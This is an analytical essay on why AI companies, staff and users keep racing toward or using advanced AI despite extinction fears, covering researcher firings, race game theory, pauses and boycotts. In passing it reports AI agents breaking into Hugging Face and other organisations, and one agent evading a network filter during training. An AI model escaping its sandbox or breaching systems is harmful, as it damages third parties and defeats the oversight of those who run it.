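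OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the company began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model, which makes the model's reasoning harder to see. It suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting Signal messages. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones.

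Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they deny that they were the source of the article. They also say they spoke to outside groups within their mandate and in coordination with board members and top executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

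OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They insisted the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but wouldn't say what the breach was.

Outsiders can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Wiblin finds the reasons they report weak, and thinks it suspicious that the reasons differ, given that the dismissal meetings were simultaneous. Alexander thinks the accusation of leaking now looks false and that the company probably punished people close to the leak to make a point. But OpenAI had let all three criticise it in public for weeks, and it did not dismiss colleagues such as Steele, who had been almost as blunt. The company may also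 have found a real breach of its rules and been less forgiving because of who had committed it.

The dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees consider the likely penalty before speaking out, and if their employer won't describe the offence, they have to guess what is punishable. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". She and the others have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures on whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. Plans to coordinate strikes between companies are likely to suffer most, because they require employees to talk to outsiders about what their employer is building.

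### When nearly all of OpenAI's staff acted together

OpenAI's staff had shown three years earlier that they could act together quickly. On November 17, 2023, the company's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had reportedly played a key role in removing Altman, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

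The OpenAI employees' letter was a conditional threat with a single clear demand, and colleagues could watch the number of signatures rise by the hour. Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left. Letting the board win could have cost employees a great deal, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A researcher who demands a slower pace has no such job offer, and success may reduce the value of their own shares.

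Staff may also have felt less strongly than the signatures suggested. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft. Kuran's theory predicts this once nearly everyone is on one side, because those who stay silent then face the penalty.

The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI gives reason to doubt that organised staff will make AI development more cautious. A staff organisation strengthens whatever most of its members want, and in 2023 they wanted their chief executive and their company back. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff would now use the same power to slow the company down, since only about 3% of them signed a much milder letter on its first day.

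### What the companies did afterwards

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI is the clearest case of staff changing what a company did. The board had refused to reinstate Altman, but it gave in within days after staff made his return a condition of staying. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for his return, but they would have had far less leverage if the staff had been willing to stay without him.

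Google's staff have had mixed success in opposing military work. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it had little reason to drop it other than the protest. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google to refuse all classified military work. Lovely reports that Google soon agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work and "any lawful use". DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise at about the time the deal went ahead, too late to test what a union could have done.

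The effect of the September 2026 outcry on AI companies is harder to judge. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too, and that Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The outcry may have prompted both statements or only made them come sooner, since Amodei had already signed the July letter. The effect on politicians is clearer. Senators from both parties called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna described the outcry as a wake-up call to Congress.

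Around the time of the dismissals, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company says it has also introduced faster monitoring of its agents and tougher guardrails for engineers who test them. These steps followed months of staff pressure, but also a series of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents, which would have given any company a reason to act. In their letter, the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors. The company answered that it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks, repeating a promise it had already made.

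Wiblin gives an example from Anthropic that is easier to trace. The company had been quietly circulating a draft federal law with a clause that would have stopped American states from imposing many safety rules on AI companies. After fierce criticism of the clause online, Anthropic said it would rewrite it. Many of the critics were from outside the company, however, and Wiblin thinks the planned revision leaves the main problem in place.

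None of these concessions settled whether to keep training more powerful models. According to Mint, Axios reported in November that researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about this, and that some researchers were calling for a pause.

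## Companies that fear extinction and still race

Employees can press a company to slow down, but its executives will still ask what their competitors would do. In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are imaginary and cover everything the companies care about, including survival. If both hold back, each gets 50. If one races alone and no disaster follows, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race and no disaster follows, they share the market and get 50 each. A disaster lowers each company's payoff by 400, whoever caused it.

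Suppose both companies put the risk of disaster at 5% if one races and 10% if both do. A company that races alone expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75. The other gets none of the gains but shares the danger, so it expects −20. If both race, each expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 = 5. The right-hand column repeats the calculations for risks of 15% and 20%.

| | Risk 5% if one races, 10% if both do | Risk 15% if one races, 20% if both do |
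|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | 75 for the racer, −20 for the other | 25 for the racer, −60 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | −40 each |

At the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A company does better by racing whether its rival holds back (75 instead of 50) or races (5 instead of −20). Both therefore race and get 5 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had held back. They do this even after accounting for the danger, since the payoffs already include the loss of 400.

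At the higher risks, the game becomes an assurance game. A company now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (50 instead of 25), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (−40 instead of −60). It should hold back only if it thinks its rival has a more than 44% chance of doing the same.

Greater fear of disaster can therefore change the outcome, but only if both companies feel it and each knows that the other does. If one company believes the higher figures and the other believes the lower ones, the less worried company will race whatever the other does. The more worried company, knowing this, does best to race too. Both will also race if both are worried but each wrongly thinks the other isn't.

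Stopping alone makes sense for a company only if its own racing adds a lot to the danger. In the right-hand column, a second racer raises the risk from 15% to 20%. If it raised the risk to 25%, racing would be worth −62.5 against −60 for holding back, and the company should stop even if its rival kept racing. An executive who thinks competitors would create most of the danger anyway can fear extinction and still race, and that belief is also the one that best suits the business.

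### How careful racers are

Companies can race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice.

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s.
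- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each does best to choose

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Below this level, a team that cut safety any further would lose more from the added danger than it gained in extra chances of winning. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If their enmity is only half as strong, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Five bitter enemies run an 80% risk.

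In this example, the risk of disaster is higher when every team can see the others' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks. When capabilities are visible, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. Two bitter enemies then run an average risk of two in three, and two teams that are almost level put almost no effort into safety.

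In this model nothing is worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so it can't represent somebody who fears extinction more than defeat. Some officials may in fact consider defeat at least as bad as extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

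*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, in a setting where catastrophe can do more harm than winning is worth. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states race when both care less about catastrophe than about the other getting ahead, especially if they are nearly level, and they pause when both fear catastrophe enough. The assurance game lies between these extremes, as does a lopsided case called Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

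The result that a state should pause if a disaster would be harmful enough is hardly surprising, because the preprint puts no upper limit on that harm. The subversion result is more useful for AI companies because it suggests that a careful leader can't rely on its own fear to slow anyone else down.

### When more fear means more racing

Raising the cost of disaster may not help if each company assumes that somebody will launch anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the payoff from launching first with the payoff from coming second. The advantage of being first is

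πV − I + D(π − π′)

where V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the project, D is the loss in a disaster, π is the probability that the company's own AI would be safe, and π′ is the probability that its rival's would be.

If the two companies are equally safe, the loss from a disaster, D, doesn't affect whether each prefers to launch first, because whoever comes second suffers the same loss. With a prize of 100, a cost of 20, a loss of 400 and an 80% chance of safety for each company, launching first is worth −20 and coming second is worth −80, so each company wants to launch first even though it expects to lose by it. If the loss rises to 4,000, both outcomes are far worse, but the advantage of launching first is still 60. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses the term "Suicide Region" for the range of prizes over which companies race at an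 expected loss.

If the company instead thinks its own AI is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the advantage of being first rises to 85 when the loss from a disaster is 400, and to 265 when the loss is 4,000. The more such a company fears disaster, the more reason it has to race. Jacob Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic in similar terms. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that nobody launches, which is the best outcome in the two-company table.

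### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. Each factor corresponds to part of the two-company game.

| Factor | What it means | Its place in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Developers expect one another to cooperate | The chance that the rival holds back |
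| Shared Upside | Everyone gains a lot from mutual cooperation | The 50 that each gets when both hold back |
| Low Exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | The payoff to a company that holds back alone |
| Low Advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | The 100 for racing alone |
| Shared Downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | The payoff when both race |

Fear of extinction acts mainly on Shared Downside, and the other four can make up for a shortage of it. In the lower-risk game, cutting the prize for racing alone from 100 to 70 reduces its expected value to 46.5. That is less than the 50 from holding back, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. In the higher-risk game, if a company holding back alone still earns 30 when there is no disaster, its expected value is −34.5. That is better than the −40 from racing, so the company should hold back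 whatever its rival does. It could earn that 30 if customers stayed with a slower but safer company.

Askell and colleagues doubt that market pressure is strong enough at present. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and a disaster would also hurt people who never bought the product. But they also question how much being first is worth. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the race may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Most of their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

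*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further and argues that even the likely winner does not gain from racing. The paper is mainly about states. It describes supporters of racing as believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If all this is right, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and a state should race.

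Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes several catastrophes more likely even for the winner, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war by a rival that fears defeat. They also doubt that being first would bring domination. A country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, so it can't treat the opponent's choice as fixed. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

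Supporters of racing argue more convincingly that some safety research needs the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slower pace might delay that research too. This is a reason to build a powerful model so that researchers can study it, but not much of a reason to start training the next one before they finish.

### Promises OpenAI and Anthropic made earlier

OpenAI made an unusual promise to its competitors in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a promise would reduce enmity towards a rival that fit this description to almost nothing, which would remove most of the danger.

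But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls itself one of the "safety-focused labs", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic. That may be consistent with the Charter if OpenAI doubts Anthropic's values or thinks AGI is more than two years away. A rival can hardly rely on the promise, though, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had broken it.

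Anthropic's best-known promise was firmer. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

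Whether that reasoning holds depends on which game the companies are in. At the lower risks, an unconditional promise to hold back gives the rival a payoff of 75, and the rival races regardless. At the higher risks, a rival that believed the promise would do best to hold back too, so withdrawing the promise removes a reason for trust. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter recalls that Dario Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at about 15% to 25%. With the imaginary payoffs used here, those figures fall in the higher-risk column, where the case for the old promise was stronger.

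Anthropic could have replaced the promise with a commitment to pause if named rivals also paused. Sam Altman came closer to that in September, when he told staff that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did, but he seems not to have specified which rivals or what pace.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI has slowed down several times since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In August it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September it announced a halt after another escape, in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. It then cancelled the planned release of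 GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Anthropic also had accidents. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

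These decisions were expensive, and they are evidence against the view that competition makes any delay impossible. They are weaker evidence that concern for the species can slow a company down, because break-ins by a company's AI agents also expose it to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His plan had three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first.

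Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, as Alberto recounts. One company moved first and its main competitor followed, which looks like what an assurance game predicts. But admitting evaluators is the least demanding stage, because it doesn't delay a model, and nobody agreed to a particular pace. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

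*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the blogger thezvi, credits both companies with a good commitment but says evaluators aren't getting the full "employee-like access" they were promised, because even companies with nothing else to hide have intellectual property to protect.

Amodei relies partly on recruitment to drive his "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. In Askell and colleagues' terms, this lowers exposure, because the staff a careful company gains make up for some of what it loses by being careful.

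Recruitment could plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice. thezvi worries that some candidates name the practice just to fit in, which could mislead the other companies. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Recruitment may also be less effective at spreading a slower pace of development, since ambitious engineers often want to work on the most capable model.

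### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something closer to an agreement on pace. Developers would commit not to cross shared capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". One such milestone might be a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

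His main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports it as a logarithm, and lower is better. If this is a natural logarithm, as is usual, it converts easily into the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct text | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
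| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major capabilities, which OpenAI can't yet identify |

The figures come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If the extrapolation is right, the next major change is about as far from the mathematics model as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. Exame stresses that the bottom row is a forecast, not the ceiling Pachocki wants. He hasn't named a ceiling or a date for it to take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

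A common limit would give AI companies a definite number to coordinate on, like the one the successful groups had in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But crossing the limit wouldn't itself cause a disaster, so the limit would probably need a penalty to enforce it.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure, as Pachocki admits. Companies test their models on different text, such as the part of its internal code that OpenAI used. Letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit during pretraining and get round it afterwards, so Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

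Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's own figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests his concern was justified, since racers take more risks when they can see that they are level. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas companies that want to keep to a limit need to know one another's position.

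Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to it, but that was only the first reaction. A company would probably want to know the number before accepting it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. The company would extend the delay if progress was too slow. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better test of concern about a shared danger than the pauses that followed accidents.

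As an experiment, the company also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research that makes later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement. The company can still use its previous model for this research during the wait, so it forgoes only the extra help the new one would give. For rules binding on everyone, Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company that would accept more restraint if its rivals did too might well choose such figures.

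Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is less substantial compared with Anthropic's own acceleration. METR, which studied the company from the inside, estimated that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. A company moving twice as fast would have to pause for 26 weeks a year to return to its old average pace.

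Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. But the company also held back the general release of some advanced models, limited the internal use of another, and moved technical staff from other work into safety and security.

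A commenter in StanislavKrym's discussion asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replies that faking a pause would be egregious and that somebody would expose it. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike the policy the company adopted in February, this promise doesn't depend on a lead over competitors. But it applies only if the company changes its mind about safety, and no stated test would force it to. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong, and Yoshua Bengio's account of his own career gives some reason for that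 doubt.

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that Monday, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45. A one-day change in either direction is weak evidence of how investors view caution, because it may have other causes, and these shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Investors who liked the essay may also have liked its proposals for regulation, which critics think would protect large companies, more than the delay.

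Neither Lotz nor WPXI reports that a rival matched the delay on the day Amodei announced it. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so a rival would need time to postpone one even if it wanted to. For some weeks, it might be hard to tell whether a competitor is using the delay to catch up or preparing to follow. Anthropic's decision in January about whether to extend the delay will be more informative, as will any change that OpenAI or Google discloses to its next training run.

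### Why they don't simply agree

Competition law is one obstacle. A company can delay its own model, but American law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay theirs might be illegal. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree to limit the rate of progress.

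The two-company table helps explain why people are suspicious of this request. At the lower risks, each company gains 45 when both stop racing. Members of a cartel also gain from restraint, and the table leaves out the customers and new competitors whom that restraint may harm. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would crush young companies and protect Anthropic.

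That worry is reasonable for expensive audits and tests, which large companies can afford more easily. It applies less to a capability limit, which would give smaller companies time to catch up while the leaders waited. A waiver could therefore cover agreements to limit training but not agreements on prices, customers or wages, though somebody independent would have to check what the companies discussed.

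De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three ways to solve collective action problems: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved. They expect that no single one will be enough for AI. A pact between AI companies would be self-organisation, but without the government's permission, a lawsuit might end it.

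Competition with China is the other obstacle to slowing down. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. American companies could accept one such delay, perhaps two. thezvi thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, which would let American companies slow down without shrinking their lead.

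The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies Roussel and colleagues' model to this plan and treats the September essay as a case of Subversion, in which the leader is willing to slow down but the laggard won't stop. According to the article, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and restricting its chips doesn't increase that fear. The article is probably too dismissive of restrictions, since they can still widen the capability gap, which also affects who races. But if China's leaders came to share the fear, the two countries could at least reach the assurance game.

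Neither government welcomed the essay. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". In Roussel and colleagues' model, this corresponds to the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's development and preserve an American monopoly. Chinese officials would find it hard to read it otherwise, since the proposal included both a slowdown and a wider American lead.

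A pact with China would also need a way to check compliance. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Later treaties could rely on satellites to count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in too. According to the article, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI accidents with Beijing.

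## What users do with the same knowledge

AI companies need customers, and customers who fear extinction could refuse to buy. In her AI Impacts article on why developers might knowingly deploy dangerous systems, Katja Grace also describes a customer who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The customer believes that the AI lawyer has bad aims of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing control as money passes to such systems. They care about this, but they hire the AI lawyer to save $9,900 because their own choice adds very little to the problem.

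If ten billion purchases like this together raised the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, each would add a risk of one in 100 billion. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would be worth a hundredth of a cent to the customer and about $800,000 to everyone else combined. The customer should hire the human lawyer only if a stranger's life counts for more than about 1/80 of their own. For the researcher who considered giving up $1 million, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

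Even a very generous customer might do more good by hiring the AI and donating the difference. In this example, paying the human lawyer saves 0.08 lives in expectation. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000, so donating the $9,900 would save about two. Most people who save money on a lawyer don't donate it.

### Worried people who keep using AI

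In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Somewhat concerned" can mean mild unease, and only 38% were very concerned. A Politico poll that month used stronger wording and also got a lower figure. In that poll, 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

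Americans were also using AI more. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Most respondents also expected AI to weaken human relationships. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) gives a lower figure for chatbots, possibly because many people now encounter language models in search engines and other software. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) mentions people relying on AI for personal matters, such as questions about health and household budgets.

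ChatGPT's weekly users rose from over 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The September figure is too early to show how people responded to that month's warnings.

In a British poll by Opinium, almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Nearly all of them had cut down rather than stopped, so they could still count as weekly users. But people are poor judges of how much they use an app and why, and mentioning frightening warnings in the question can lead them to say they reacted.

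Fearing AI and using it aren't necessarily inconsistent. Even Jacob Coxon advised people to keep using their chatbots. Most worried people want rules that apply to everyone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Few want AI stopped altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

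### Why people use what they would pay to abolish

Among social media users, economists have measured this combination of wanting a product and wishing it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

The researchers offered each student a series of sums to find the lowest payment they would accept. If the student was selected, a computer made an offer, and the student received that amount only if it was above their minimum. Overstating their minimum could therefore lose them the payment but never raise it.

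Students first named a price for quitting alone, then a price for quitting when the researchers had also offered every other participating student at their university money to quit. Finally, they said what they would accept, or pay, to have all participating students quit, including themselves. The researchers said they would carry out one of the group versions if they recruited more than two thirds of the university's students.

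| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted when others had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The top and third rows show why people stay. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. That user wants $55 to quit while others stay, so quitting alone must be worth about −$79, which is worse than staying. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

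The second row shows that an agreement to quit would be hard to keep. Even when others had been asked to leave, the average user still wanted to be paid $39 to quit. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game, so users would need a way to enforce the agreement even if they trusted one another.

A general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits can't explain the students' answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people don't feel left out for not having, and users wanted a substantial payment before they would have everyone give up maps. People who don't use TikTok also seem to want it gone. When The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) includes these non-users, the average amount that students would pay to be rid of TikTok rises from $24 to $43.

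Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably value the apps more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Students also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it, so the averages may understate how many feel trapped.

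Chatbots could trap people in much the same way if those without them fall behind at work or in class. Users who fear extinction face a trap even without that pressure. A user who quits alone gives up the chatbot but gets very little of the benefit of quitting, much as a household that pays for a week of street lighting covers the whole bill for light that mostly benefits its neighbors.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked consumers a hypothetical question about other products, and a large share said they would like companies to release new versions less often. The majority who want AI development to slow down are asking for something similar.

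### A boycott over politics and war

The best-known boycott of an AI company, QuitGPT, had little to do with extinction. It began in early 2026, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US immigration authorities' use of a tool based on an OpenAI model to screen job applications. Organisers at first reported 17,000 pledges and later 700,000. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* notes that nobody had independently verified the larger figure.

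The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13% after OpenAI agreed to a deal with the Pentagon. The fall in downloads may be the more useful figure, because an app that normally loses few users can lose four times as many without shrinking much.

The campaign soon claimed 2.5 million supporters. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that count included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost less than 0.3% of them even if all 2.5 million had left. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, and the real loss must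 have been smaller. By September ChatGPT had gained roughly 300 million users.

Boycotters disagree about whether free users should bother quitting ChatGPT. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion piece, tells them to delete the app because their conversations "still feed the machine". In the discussion of *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt*, a commenter points out that a free user who leaves also saves OpenAI the cost of answering their questions. Losing free users could help or hurt the company, and the effect may depend mostly on how much investors care about the number of users.

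Anthropic gained from the boycott. *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026) reports that its Claude app reached first place in Apple's App Store after the company refused to allow the government certain uses of its technology. Customers can evidently reward a company for restraint when the issue is in the news and the alternative is about as good. In the two-company game, a careful company that keeps its customers can afford to hold back even while its rival races.

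But Anthropic had refused particular uses of its models, and customers who switched didn't have to accept a less capable product. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months over extinction risk, its customers would be left with an older model, and some would probably leave. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude also moves money between two companies in the same race, which does little for someone who fears the race itself.

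### What a safer product would have to offer

A customer who pays extra for a "safer" chatbot may just want one that protects their privacy and gives correct answers. Paying to lower the risk of extinction is closer to making a donation, because the benefit goes to everyone and not just the person who pays. An experiment that offered people safer AI at a higher price would have to separate these motives to show whether fear of extinction affects what they buy.

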